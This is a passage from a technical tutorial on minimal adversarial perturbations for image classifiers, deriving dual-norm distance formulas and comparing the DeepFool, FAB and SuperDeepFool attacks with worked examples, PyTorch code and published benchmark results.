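In l-infinity, a perturbation of size 1 can change every coordinate by 1. The best choice moves each one in whichever direction helps, so the rate is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient difference, $3 + 4 = 7$ for class 3. In l1, the changes may add up to only 1, and the best choice spends all of it on the coordinate with the steepest slope, which gives a rate of 4. The general definition is

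$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|v\| \le 1} w \cdot v,$$

and $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm of $w$. The dual of l-infinity is l1, the dual of l1 is l-infinity, and l2 is its own dual.

The proof that the formula holds in these norms uses Hölder's inequality. For $p$ and $q$ with $1/p + 1/q = 1$, where $1/\infty$ counts as 0, the inequality states that

$$|w \cdot \delta| \le \|w\|_q \, \|\delta\|_p.$$

For $p = \infty$ and $q = 1$, it takes one line to check:

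$$\Big|\sum_i w_i \delta_i\Big| \le \sum_i |w_i|\,|\delta_i| \le \max_i |\delta_i| \cdot \sum_i |w_i|.$$

Swapping the roles of $w$ and $\delta$ gives the case $p = 1$. For $p = 2$, the inequality holds because a cosine is at most 1.

Any perturbation that makes the linearised logits equal satisfies $w_k \cdot \delta = g_k$. Hölder's inequality then gives $g_k \le \|w_k\|_q \|\delta\|_p$, and dividing by the dual norm gives

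$$\|\delta\|_p \ge \frac{g_k}{\|w_k\|_q}.$$

So no smaller perturbation reaches the hyperplane. To finish the proof, we need a perturbation that reaches it and has exactly this size:

| Size measured in | Dual norm | Smallest perturbation | Distance to class 2 | Distance to class 3 | Step to class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | l2 | $\dfrac{g_k}{\lVert w_k\rVert_2^2}\, w_k$ | 1 | 0.4 | $(-0.24,\ 0.32)$ |
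| l-infinity | l1 | $\dfrac{g_k}{\lVert w_k\rVert_1}\, \operatorname{sign}(w_k)$ | 1 | $2/7 \approx 0.286$ | $(-2/7,\ 2/7)$ |
| l1 | l-infinity | change only the coordinate $i$ with the largest $\lvert w_{k,i}\rvert$, by $g_k / w_{k,i}$ | 1 | 0.5 | $(0,\ 0.5)$ |

Here $\operatorname{sign}(w_k)$ replaces every positive entry of the vector with 1 and every negative entry with $-1$. The dot product of each perturbation with $w_k$ is $g_k$, so all three reach the hyperplane. The l2 step moves the example's input to $(0.76, 1.32)$, where the logits are 2.84 for classes 1 and 3 and 1.52 for class 2. An attacker has to go slightly further, because the step only produces a tie.

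Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, give the argument from Hölder's inequality. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, start from the definition of the dual norm instead, which proves the formula for any norm at all. Chan points out why l-infinity needs this kind of argument: the usual method of setting a derivative to zero fails, because the largest entry of a vector isn't a differentiable function of the vector. For $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give a single formula for the step, whose $i$-th entry is

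$$\delta_i = \frac{g_k}{\|w_k\|_q^q}\, |w_{k,i}|^{q-1} \operatorname{sign}(w_{k,i}).$$

At $q = 2$ this is the l2 step, and as $q$ falls towards 1 it approaches the l-infinity step. The closed form for projecting a point onto a plane in any norm predates the attacks. Mangasarian (1997) used it in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* to fit linear classifiers.

The choice of norm matters far more for an image than for an input with two coordinates. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 colour values, has a gradient difference whose entries all have the same absolute value $a$. The linearised distance is $g_k/a$ in l1, about $g_k/(55a)$ in l2 and $g_k/(3072a)$ in l-infinity. Thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large change in the logits, so a network can look fragile in l-infinity but robust in l1 at the same input.

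If the gradient difference is zero, the linearised logits never meet and the distance is infinite. Elsayed and colleagues use the ratio as a training objective to push boundaries away from the training data, and they add a small constant such as $10^{-6}$ to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Someone who is only measuring distances should omit the constant and treat an infinite or very large value as a warning that the gradients may carry no information.

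### The nearest face

With $K$ classes there are $K - 1$ hyperplanes. In the linear approximation, the predicted class keeps its label as long as no rival overtakes it:

$$w_k \cdot \delta \le g_k \quad \text{for every } k \ne c.$$

Each inequality restricts the perturbed input to one side of a hyperplane, and together the inequalities define a polyhedron around $x$. The minimal perturbation of the linearised classifier is the shortest vector from $x$ to the boundary of this polyhedron.

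To get out, a perturbation has to break at least one inequality. Breaking the one for class $k$ takes a size of more than $d_k$, so nothing up to the smallest $d_k$ gets out. The step to the nearest hyperplane also can't have crossed another one on the way, because every other hyperplane is at least as far from $x$. It therefore ends on a face of the polyhedron, where the nearest class ties with the predicted class for the highest logit. The distance to the boundary of the whole region is

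$$\min_{k \ne c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_k(x)}{\|\nabla f_k(x) - \nabla f_c(x)\|_q},$$

and the class that attains the minimum is the one on the other side. Mangasarian (1997), in *Polyhedral Boundary Projection*, states the general result: for a polyhedron given by $m$ inequalities, finding the nearest boundary point in any norm comes down to taking the smallest of $m$ numbers that are easy to compute.

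Continuing the PyTorch code from the previous section, the whole calculation is short:

```python
z = logits(x)
c = z.argmax()
gap = z[c] - z                    # 0, 1, 2
diff = J - J[c]                   # (0, 0), (0, -1), (-3, 4)
dist = gap / diff.norm(dim=1)     # nan, 1.0, 0.4
dist[c] = float("inf")            # ignore the predicted class itself
nearest = dist.argmin()           # 2, which is class 3 counting from 0
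```

Passing `p=1` to `norm` gives the l-infinity distances, and `p=float("inf")` gives the l1 distances.

The argument works only for the nearest class. Suppose a toy classifier has logits $x_1$, $x_2$ and 0 for classes A, B and C. At $(3, 1)$, the linearised distances are about 1.41 to B and 3 to C. The step of length 3 ends at $(0, 1)$, where A and C tie at 0, but B's logit is 1, so the label is B. The nearest point of C's region is the origin, about 3.16 away. The ratio can therefore underestimate the distance to a chosen target class, even when the classifier is perfectly linear. Entering a polyhedron is harder than leaving one because all its inequalities must hold at once.

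### When the formula is exact

For a linear classifier, the smallest ratio is the true distance to the boundary. The same holds for a ReLU network if no hidden unit switches on or off within that distance of the input. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, and Croce and colleagues show how to check this condition using the same formula.

Let $u_j(x)$ be the input to hidden unit $j$, the number to which the ReLU is applied. The unit switches where $u_j = 0$. As long as all the units stay in their current states, $u_j$ is a linear function of $x$, so the distance to the place where unit $j$ switches is

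$$\frac{|u_j(x)|}{\|\nabla u_j(x)\|_q}.$$

The smallest of these values over all hidden units is the radius within which the network is exactly linear. Call it $r$. There are two cases, which Croce and colleagues state as a theorem:

- If the smallest linearised distance is at most $r$, it equals the size of the minimal perturbation.
- If it is larger than $r$, every perturbation smaller than $r$ leaves the label unchanged, so $r$ is a guaranteed lower bound.

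Both hold because the network and its linear approximation agree everywhere within $r$ of the input. Any boundary of the approximation within that distance is therefore also a boundary of the network, and if the approximation has none there, neither does the network.

In the example, the inputs to the three hidden units are 1, 1 and $-1$, and their gradients are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, -2)$. The first two units switch at distance 1, and the third at $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.447$. Since 0.4 is less than 0.447, the estimate for class 3 is exact, and the minimal l2 perturbation of this input has size 0.4. The l-infinity estimate is exact too, because $2/7$ is less than $1/3$, the distance at which the third unit switches in that norm.

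The estimate of 1 for class 2 is too high. The third unit feeds into class 2's logit but not class 1's, so once it switches on, the gap between the two logits shrinks faster than the Jacobian at $(1, 1)$ predicts. The gap then becomes $3x_2 - x_1$, which reaches zero at $(1.2, 0.4)$, 0.632 from the input. This error doesn't change the distance to the nearest boundary here because class 3 is closer. If class 3 didn't exist, the formula would overestimate that distance by more than half.

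Croce and colleagues tried the check in the l2 norm on handwritten digits, traffic signs and pictures of clothing, with three network designs for each. In normally trained networks, it succeeded on between 0% and 1.12% of the test images, and on none in the convolutional networks. This is unsurprising, as one badly placed unit among a thousand or more is enough to make the check fail. When it fails, the estimate is no longer guaranteed, but it may still be accurate, since the unit's switch may barely change the gradient or may lie in a direction unrelated to the nearest boundary.

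Training can make a network easier to check by pushing the switching points away from the data. Croce and colleagues did this by adding a penalty for switching points and boundaries that lie close to a training image. In a network with one hidden layer, the share of traffic-sign images that passed the check rose from 1.12% to 99.97%, and the test error fell slightly. The share stayed at zero for the convolutional traffic-sign network. When the check succeeds, it gives the true minimal distance, which can be used to test attacks. On one traffic-sign network, it gave this distance for 12,596 of 12,630 test images. The Carlini-Wagner attack, a slow attack based on general-purpose optimisation, was then among the strongest, but for 2,330 of these images its perturbation was at least 10% larger than necessary.

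Computing $r$ takes much more work than computing the estimate, because it needs a gradient for every hidden unit, not just every class. Lee and colleagues obtain these gradients by running a number of modified inputs proportional to $d$ through the network in parallel. They also describe a check along a single direction that takes less computation. The inputs that share an on-off pattern form a convex polyhedron, so if the pattern is the same at both ends of a step, the network is linear all the way along it. One forward pass at the end of the step shows whether the pattern has changed. If it hasn't, the step has reached a real boundary, and its size is an upper bound on the minimal perturbation. There may still be a closer boundary in another direction, beyond a point where some hidden unit switches on or off.

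### Rescaling and shifting the logits

Multiplying every logit by the same positive constant doesn't change the linearised distance in any of these norms, because the constant multiplies both the gap and the dual norm and cancels. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the distance either, because the gap and the gradients stay the same. Croce and Hein prove that their whole attack returns the same adversarial input for the original logits and for logits altered in these ways.

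The added term doesn't have to be constant. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, note that adding the same function of the input to all the outputs leaves the gradient differences unchanged. This is why the denominator has to contain the difference between two gradients. Adding $100x_1$ to every logit in the example changes the rows of the Jacobian to $(102, 1)$, $(102, 0)$ and $(99, 5)$, but leaves all the labels and differences the same. Dividing class 3's gap by the length of its own gradient would then give about 0.02 instead of the correct 0.4.

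The multiplier, however, must be constant. Softmax in effect multiplies the logit gap by a positive factor that varies with the input, and the slope of that factor distorted the distance computed from the probabilities.

### Valid input ranges

The calculation so far allows the perturbed input to leave the valid range. Pixels have to stay between 0 and 1, and many start at one of these limits. For example, most of a handwritten digit's image is pure black. A pixel at 0 can't get any darker, so it can't contribute if following the gradient difference would mean darkening it.

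Suppose both coordinates in the example have to stay between 0 and 1, which puts the input $(1, 1)$ in a corner. The best l2 step towards class 3 was $(-0.24, 0.32)$, but $x_2$ can no longer rise. Clipping the result back into range gives $(0.76, 1)$, where class 1 still leads class 3 by 1.28. Only lowering $x_1$ can close the gap, and it does so at a rate of 3 per unit, so $x_1$ has to fall by $2/3$ to reach the hyperplane. The l2 distance to class 3 therefore rises from 0.4 to about 0.67. The l1 and l-infinity distances are also about 0.67, because only one coordinate can usefully move.

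Limits can also put a hyperplane out of reach altogether. The most that valid changes can close the gap to class $k$, with every pixel pushed all the way to its more helpful limit, is

$$\sum_{i:\, w_{k,i} > 0} w_{k,i}\,(1 - x_i) \;+\; \sum_{i:\, w_{k,i} < 0} |w_{k,i}|\, x_i.$$

If this total is less than $g_k$, no valid input lies on the hyperplane. For class 3 in the example, the total is 3, which exceeds the gap of 2. If $x_1$ couldn't fall below 0.5, the total would be 1.5, so class 3 would be unreachable in the linear approximation, and class 2, at an estimated distance of 1, would become the nearest class. The limits can therefore change both which boundary is nearest and how far away it is.

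Restricting inputs to the valid range can only increase the distance to a hyperplane, so the unrestricted formula never overestimates the valid distance. Hein and Andriushchenko show that the exact valid distance can be computed in all three norms in about the time it takes to sort the $d$ coordinates, and that the same procedure detects when the hyperplane contains no valid point. In that case, Croce and Hein's attack moves to the corner of the valid range closest to the hyperplane and computes a new linear approximation there.

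## Repeating the estimate until the label changes: the DeepFool attack

The linearised distance is right if the gradients stay the same all the way to the boundary. In most networks they don't, so a step of that length stops short of the boundary or goes past it. DeepFool takes the step, computes a new Jacobian at the new point, and repeats until the label changes.

### The algorithm

Let $x$ be an input with predicted class $c$, and set $x_0 = x$. Each iteration of the l2 version, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define it, has five steps:

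1. Compute the logits and their Jacobian at the current point $x_i$.
2. For every rival class $k$, compute the logit gap $g_k$ and the gradient difference $w_k$ at $x_i$.
3. Find the class $l$ with the smallest linearised distance $g_k / \|w_k\|_2$.
4. Step to that class's linearised boundary: $x_{i+1} = x_i + r_i$, where $r_i = \dfrac{g_l}{\|w_l\|_2^2}\, w_l$.
5. If the label at $x_{i+1}$ is still $c$, return to step 1.

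When the label changes, DeepFool adds up all the steps and multiplies the total by 1.02. Class $c$ stays fixed, but $l$ can change from one iteration to the next. For another norm, the previous section gives the distance for step 3 and the move for step 4.

The earlier PyTorch code needs only a loop around it:

```python
def deepfool(x, max_iter=50):
    c = logits(x).argmax()
    total = torch.zeros_like(x)
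    for _ in range(max_iter):
        z, J = logits(x + total), jacrev(logits)(x + total)
        if z.argmax() != c:
            break
        gap, diff = z[c] - z, J - J[c]
        dist = gap / diff.norm(dim=1)
        dist[c] = float("inf")
        k = dist.argmin()
        total = total + dist[k] * diff[k] / diff[k].norm()
    return 1.02 * total

deepfool(x)                       # (-0.2448, 0.3264)
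```

In the three-class network, the first step from $(1, 1)$ ends in a tie between classes 1 and 3. The factor of 1.02 breaks the tie and puts class 3 ahead by 0.04.

### A curved boundary

To see what the repetition does, take a classifier with two classes whose logit gap is

$$f(x, y) = x^2 + 4y^2 - 4.$$

The boundary is an ellipse that crosses the axes at $x = \pm 2$ and $y = \pm 1$. The starting point, $(3, 2)$, lies outside it. The gap there is 21 and the gradient is $(6, 16)$, with length 17.09, so the first estimate of the distance is $21/17.09 = 1.23$.

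| Steps taken | Point | Gap | Linearised distance from here | Distance from $(3, 2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(3, 2)$ | 21 | 1.23 | 0 |
| 1 | $(2.57, 0.85)$ | 5.48 | 0.64 | 1.23 |
| 2 | $(2.18, 0.34)$ | 1.21 | 0.24 | 1.86 |
| 3 | $(1.98, 0.21)$ | 0.10 | 0.02 | 2.06 |
| 4 | $(1.96, 0.20)$ | 0.0008 | 0.0002 | 2.08 |

The closest boundary point is near $(1.73, 0.51)$, at a distance of 1.96. The first estimate is therefore 37% too small, and DeepFool's final answer is 6% too large.

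The first estimate is too small because the slope falls from 17.09 at the start to about 4.2 at the boundary, so the gap closes more slowly than the first gradient implies. The final answer is too large because each step takes the shortest route from the current point, regardless of where the attack began. At $(3, 2)$ the gap is steepest in $y$, so the first step mostly lowers $y$. By the time the gradient has turned towards $x$, the attack is already heading for a part of the ellipse that isn't the closest to $(3, 2)$.

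The example also shows why the factor of 1.02 matters. After a step $(\delta_x, \delta_y)$ to the linearised boundary, the gap is exactly $\delta_x^2 + 4\delta_y^2$, which is always positive, so the points approach the ellipse from outside and never cross it. In exact arithmetic, the loop would run forever and never reach the final multiplication.

Programmers have fixed this in different ways. A PyTorch version, *deepfool.py*, applies the factor every time it tests the label, and computes the next gradients at the enlarged perturbation. On the ellipse it stops after four steps, with a perturbation of size 2.08. CleverHans adds 0.00001 to every gap, which pushes the fifth step just over the boundary, and multiplies by 1.02 only at the end. Its perturbation has size 2.12, ignoring its limits on pixel values. Both programs run for at most 50 iterations and by default consider only the ten classes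 with the highest logits.

### Newton's method with many unknowns

Newton's method solves an equation $f(x) = 0$ in one unknown by following the tangent line to zero and starting again from there. With one equation and many unknowns, the linear approximation is zero on a whole hyperplane, so the method needs a rule for choosing a point on it. If the rule is to take the nearest point, the change at each update is

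$$r_i = -\frac{f(x_i)}{v \cdot v}\, v, \qquad \text{with } v = \nabla f(x_i),$$

which is DeepFool's step for two classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out this connection and give the older name, the normal flow method. The usual version, as *Simple Approximate Varieties for Sets of Empirical Points* (2010) describes it, stops when the steps become tiny. DeepFool stops when the label changes.

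The connection helps because mathematicians have studied when Newton's method converges. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, give a condition for the case of two classes. Suppose that a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the input contains a boundary point, that the gradient has length at least $\zeta$ everywhere in the ball, and that it changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. Their proposition states that DeepFool's iterations converge to a boundary point if

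$$\varepsilon < \left(\frac{\zeta}{\beta}\right)^2.$$

The main idea of the proof is sound. After a step of length $s_n$, the linear approximation predicts a gap of zero, so the true gap is at most $\beta s_n^2/2$. Dividing by the gradient's length gives the next step:

$$s_{n+1} \le \frac{\beta}{2\zeta}\, s_n^2.$$

Once a step is shorter than $2\zeta/\beta$, the steps after it shrink rapidly.

The stated condition can't be right, though. The ratio $\zeta/\beta$ is a length, so the inequality compares a length with a squared length, and whether it holds depends on the units. The proof relies on a different inequality, $\beta\varepsilon/\zeta^2 < 1$. One counterexample in one dimension is $f(x) = \arctan(x/300)$ with a starting point of 600. A ball of radius 630 contains the boundary at zero, and $(\zeta/\beta)^2$ is about 673, so the condition holds. But the updates go from 600 to $-1{,}061$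 to $4{,}185$ and keep moving further from the boundary. The attack would stop at $-1{,}061$, where the label has changed, after travelling 1,661 to cross a boundary 600 away.

Polyak and Tremba (2017), in *Solving underdetermined nonlinear equations by Newton-like method*, prove a version that doesn't depend on the units. In the same notation, their main condition is

$$q = \frac{\beta\, |f(x_0)|}{2\zeta^2} < 1,$$

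and the ball must have a radius of at least $(2\zeta/\beta)(q + q^2 + q^4 + q^8 + \dots)$, so that the iterations stay inside it. After $n$ steps, the gap is then at most $(2\zeta^2/\beta)\, q^{2^n}$. The exponent doubles every time, which is why the gap on the ellipse falls from 0.10 to 0.0008 in one step and to about $0.00000005$ in the next.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. On the ellipse, $\beta$ is 8, so for a starting gap of 21 the condition requires a gradient longer than 9.2 throughout the ball, but near the boundary the gradient's length is only about 4. The attack still converges, and the condition holds by the time it reaches $(1.98, 0.21)$.

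Neither result covers an ordinary ReLU network, whose gradient changes abruptly when a unit switches on or off. *A Newton-type Method for Non-smooth Under-determined Systems of Equations* (Pinta, 2025) extends the theory to functions with kinks. If the method starts near the solutions and certain conditions hold, including that the gradients are bounded away from zero, each step multiplies the remaining distance by a factor that tends to zero.

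All of this concerns reaching some point on the boundary, and Polyak and Tremba say they can't guarantee finding the solution closest to the start. With more than two classes, the nearest rival class can also change between steps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe DeepFool as greedy and don't guarantee that it finds the smallest perturbation.

### The 2015 experiments

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool on six image classifiers and compared it with two earlier attacks, the optimiser that Szegedy and colleagues had used and the fast gradient sign method. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, changing every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss. The table gives the average l2 size of the perturbation divided by the l2 norm of the image, with the time per image in brackets.

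| Network and dataset | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | not reported |
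| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | not reported |

DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. On GoogLeNet, changing the label took an average perturbation of about 1/500 of the image's norm. DeepFool found slightly smaller perturbations than the optimiser and was at least 30 times faster. The ImageNet times come from a graphics card and the others from a 2015 laptop.

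DeepFool's 25-fold advantage over the fast gradient sign method on GoogLeNet partly reflects how the researchers compared the two attacks. They gave the fast gradient sign method one step size for the whole dataset, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of the images, so easy images got much larger perturbations than necessary. They also measured perturbations in the l2 norm, but the fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same amount, which suits the l-infinity norm. When they measured both attacks in l-infinity on the four smaller networks, DeepFool's perturbations were about two to three times smaller.

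They also tried to make the four smaller networks more robust by training them for five more passes through the training data, using only images that DeepFool had perturbed. The average perturbation needed to fool a network rose by 50% for the MNIST networks and by about 40% for Network in Network. Because DeepFool supplied both the training images and the measurements, some of the gain may have been resistance to DeepFool in particular. Accuracy on unperturbed images didn't fall. Network in Network's test error was 11.2%, compared with 11.5% after training on clean images.

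Training on fast gradient sign images instead raised that error to 21.2% and made some networks less robust. The researchers suspected that the perturbations were too large. To check, they doubled and tripled DeepFool's perturbations before training on them, and robustness fell. A large enough perturbation can make a handwritten 1 really look like a 7, and the network then learns from a wrong label.

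In another test, they fine-tuned Network in Network on fast gradient sign images at a lower learning rate and measured its robustness with both the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool. The fast gradient sign method overstated the benefit of the training and did not show that robustness fell after the first pass. They concluded that a poor attack can mislead researchers about how training affects a network. Later experiments raised the same problem with DeepFool.

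### Stopping too late and in the wrong direction

DeepFool stops at the first misclassified point it reaches, which may lie well past the boundary. Suppose the attack starts inside the ellipse, at $(1, 0)$. The gap is 3 and the gradient has length 2, so the first step has length 1.5 and ends at $(2.5, 0)$. The label has changed, so DeepFool stops there, although the step crossed the boundary at $(2, 0)$, only 1 from the start.

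To see how common this is, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues scaled down DeepFool's perturbations for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-18, an 18-layer network. The share of images that fooled the network dropped sharply only when the perturbations were down to about 90% of their original size. If the perturbations had ended on the boundary, even a slight reduction would have restored the original labels. The factor of 1.02 can explain only about two percentage points of the 10% reduction.

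The other defect is the direction of the total perturbation. Where the boundary is smooth, the line from the input to the nearest boundary point is perpendicular to the boundary, because otherwise a neighbouring boundary point would be closer. Each DeepFool step is perpendicular to the linearised boundary it aims for, but the steps point in different directions, and their sum need not be perpendicular to the boundary where the attack ends.

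The cosine of the angle between the total step and the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it, measures this error. A minimal perturbation has a cosine of 1. For the path from $(3, 2)$ on the ellipse, it is 0.79, an angle of 37 degrees. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured it on three CIFAR-10 networks, using the gradient at the perturbed image:

| Network | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
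| LeNet | 0.89 | 27° |
| ResNet-18 | 0.14 | 82° |
| WRN-28-10, a wide 28-layer network | 0.21 | 78° |

On the two larger networks, then, DeepFool's total step was closer to parallel with the boundary than to perpendicular.

The cosine doesn't directly give the error in the distance. If the boundary were flat, a cosine of 0.21 would make the step 4.8 times too long, but on WRN-28-10, DeepFool's median perturbation was 0.26, about three times the 0.09 that the best of seven attacks found. A cosine of 1 doesn't guarantee a minimal perturbation either. The step from $(1, 0)$ is exactly perpendicular to the ellipse where it crosses, but the nearest boundary point is near $(1.33, 0.75)$, only 0.82 away.

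The direction seems to matter more than the late stop, because searching back along the step for the boundary reduced DeepFool's perturbation on WRN-28-10 only from 0.19 to 0.16. The paper doesn't explain why the 0.19 differs from the 0.26 in its other comparison. Later attacks such as FAB and SuperDeepFool also correct the direction.

The size of this error varies between networks, which can make comparisons between them misleading. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Max-pooling more than doubled DeepFool's estimate of the median distance, from 0.40 to 0.90. Five other attacks found smaller perturbations for both versions, and their estimates rose by only 21% to 56%, so DeepFool greatly overestimated the benefit of the pooling layer.

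In the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, an attack scores 100 if it always matches the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found. On CIFAR-10 in the l2 norm, two implementations of DeepFool scored 40.6 and 32.3, among the five worst results, while the best attack scored 92.9. The better DeepFool implementation took 21 seconds, compared with 278 for the best attack. The two implementations found an adversarial image for 98.6% and 84.9% of the inputs.

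Researchers still use DeepFool to measure distances. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) uses it to compare the worst-case robustness of several defences, and *Adversarial Library* (2025) added a faster version that processes many images in parallel and stops separately for each. The size of any perturbation that changes the label is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, even if the perturbation's direction is poor.

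Trends in an upper bound need more careful interpretation. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) ran DeepFool after every pass through the training data, and restarted it from noisier copies of an image whenever it failed. After an initial jump, the average distance DeepFool found fell as training went on, and they concluded that the boundary moves closer to the images. That may well be true, but the average could also fall if the boundary stayed where it was and DeepFool became better at finding it.

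## Finding a smaller perturbation: the FAB and SuperDeepFool attacks

Each DeepFool step takes the shortest route to the boundary from the current point, so the steps can add up to a longer perturbation than necessary. Two later attacks use the same linear approximation but also take the original input into account in every iteration. Croce and Hein's Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack biases each step towards the original input. SuperDeepFool, by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, runs DeepFool to the boundary and then corrects the direction of the total step from the original input.

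### Projection within the pixel limits

FAB and DeepFool both begin each iteration by finding the class with the smallest linearised distance. DeepFool then steps to that class's hyperplane as if pixels could take any value, and implementations clip the result to the valid range afterwards. FAB instead finds the closest point on the hyperplane that is also a valid image.

Suppose an input has three coordinates, the logit gap is 2 and the gradient difference is $(4, 2, 1)$. The coordinates can rise by at most 0.1, 0.5 and 1 before they reach their limits. If all three rise together, they close the gap at a rate of 7 until the first reaches its limit at 0.1, which closes 0.7. The other two continue at a rate of 3 until the second stops at 0.5, bringing the total closed to 1.9. The third closes the last 0.1 alone and stops at 0.6, so the l-infinity distance is 0.6. Without limits the distance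 would be $2/7 \approx 0.29$, but that step would close only 1.26 of the gap after clipping.

The calculation takes about as long as sorting $d$ numbers because it has to process the coordinates in the order they reach their limits. In l2, each coordinate moves in proportion to its entry in the gradient difference instead of at the same speed as the others. In l1, the coordinates move one at a time, steepest first. Except for very small networks, these calculations take much less time than running the network.

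### One iteration of FAB

Let $x_0$ be the original input, $x_i$ the current point and $P$ the projection onto the current hyperplane within the pixel limits. FAB projects both points:

$$\delta_i = P(x_i) - x_i, \qquad \delta_{\text{orig}} = P(x_0) - x_0.$$

Without the pixel limits, a DeepFool step would end at $P(x_i)$. $P(x_0)$ is the point on the hyperplane closest to the original input. If the hyperplane were the true boundary, moving to $P(x_0)$ would be the smallest perturbation that reaches it. But the hyperplane is computed from the gradients at $x_i$, so it may approximate the boundary poorly around $P(x_0)$.

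FAB therefore takes a weighted average of the two, with most of the weight on $P(x_i)$. The weight on $P(x_0)$ is

$$\alpha = \min\left\{ \frac{\|\delta_i\|_p}{\|\delta_i\|_p + \|\delta_{\text{orig}}\|_p},\ \alpha_{\max} \right\}.$$

When the current point is nearly on the boundary, $\|\delta_i\|_p$ is small and so is $\alpha$, which keeps the attack where its approximation is good. Croce and Hein set $\alpha_{\max}$ to 0.1 for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The next point is

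$$x_{i+1} = (1 - \alpha)(x_i + \eta\,\delta_i) + \alpha\,(x_0 + \eta\,\delta_{\text{orig}}),$$

clipped to the valid range. With $\eta = 1$ it would lie exactly on the hyperplane. FAB uses $\eta = 1.05$, a slight extrapolation that helps it cross the boundary, much like DeepFool's factor of 1.02. None of these settings is a step size in the usual sense, because the distances to the hyperplane determine how far the attack moves.

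DeepFool stops when the label changes, but FAB carries on. If $x_{i+1}$ has a new label, FAB records it, provided it is the closest adversarial point so far, and then moves a tenth of the way back:

$$x_{i+1} \leftarrow 0.1\,x_0 + 0.9\,x_{i+1}.$$

This backward step usually returns the perturbed point to the original class, close to the boundary, and the next iteration crosses the boundary again slightly closer to the original input.

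The ellipse from the previous section shows the effect. The logit gap is $x^2 + 4y^2 - 4$, the attack starts at $(3, 2)$, and DeepFool ends 2.08 from that starting point. The table lists FAB's points before any backward step, with no limits on the coordinates.

| Iteration | $\alpha$ | Point | Label changed | Distance from $(3, 2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | $(2.55, 0.79)$ | no | 1.29 |
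| 2 | 0.100 | $(2.11, 0.31)$ | no | 1.91 |
| 3 | 0.086 | $(1.90, 0.29)$ | yes | 2.03 |
| 4 | 0.079 | $(1.86, 0.37)$ | yes | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.081 | $(1.83, 0.40)$ | yes | 1.98 |
| 6 | 0.083 | $(1.81, 0.43)$ | yes | 1.97 |

The minimum is 1.96. FAB moves along the ellipse towards the closest point, and most of the improvement comes after the first success, when DeepFool would have stopped.

### Final search and restarts

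After its last iteration, usually the hundredth, FAB searches the line between the original input and the best adversarial point, $x_{\text{out}}$. Let $h$ be the new class's logit minus the original class's. It is positive at $x_{\text{out}}$ and negative at $x_0$, so it is zero somewhere in between. If $h$ were linear along the line, the crossing would be at

$$x_{\text{out}} - \frac{h(x_{\text{out}})}{h(x_{\text{out}}) - h(x_0)}\,(x_{\text{out}} - x_0).$$

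For example, if the new class leads by 1 at $x_{\text{out}}$ and trails by 4 at $x_0$, the crossing should be a fifth of the way from $x_{\text{out}}$ back to $x_0$. FAB evaluates the network at that point, then uses the point to replace the endpoint where $h$ has the same sign. It does this three times, using one forward pass each time.

FAB can then restart from a random point whose distance from the original input is half the size of the best perturbation so far. Restarts help most on networks trained to resist attack. At an l-infinity budget of 0.35 on one such MNIST network, FAB reduced robust accuracy to 48.7% with one start, 32.0% with ten and 23.8% with a hundred, while DeepFool left it at 89.8%.

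Croce and Hein used the same network to test which of their changes mattered. Averaging with $P(x_0)$ improved on DeepFool even without the backward step. Averaging also helped when the backward step was included, and restarts improved that attack both with and without averaging. Each part of FAB seems to contribute, although this test covered only one network and one norm.

### FAB compared with PGD

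The usual alternative is projected gradient descent (PGD), a fixed-budget attack that repeatedly follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss and, whenever the perturbation exceeds the budget, moves it back to the nearest allowed one. The table shows robust accuracy averaged over several networks and five budgets for each, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. FAB and PGD each used 100 starts on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and ten (five in l1) on Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet sorted into nine broad classes.

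| Data and norm | DeepFool | PGD | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, l2 | 56.10 | 44.94 | 35.57 |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 58.81 | 46.07 | 45.47 |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, l1 | 64.47 | 49.51 | 29.46 |
| Restricted ImageNet, l2 | 45.69 | 31.75 | 33.24 |
| Restricted ImageNet, l-infinity | 35.61 | 26.91 | 27.83 |
| Restricted ImageNet, l1 | 71.31 | 40.64 | 38.12 |

The l1 figures in the DeepFool column are for SparseFool, a variant that changes few pixels.

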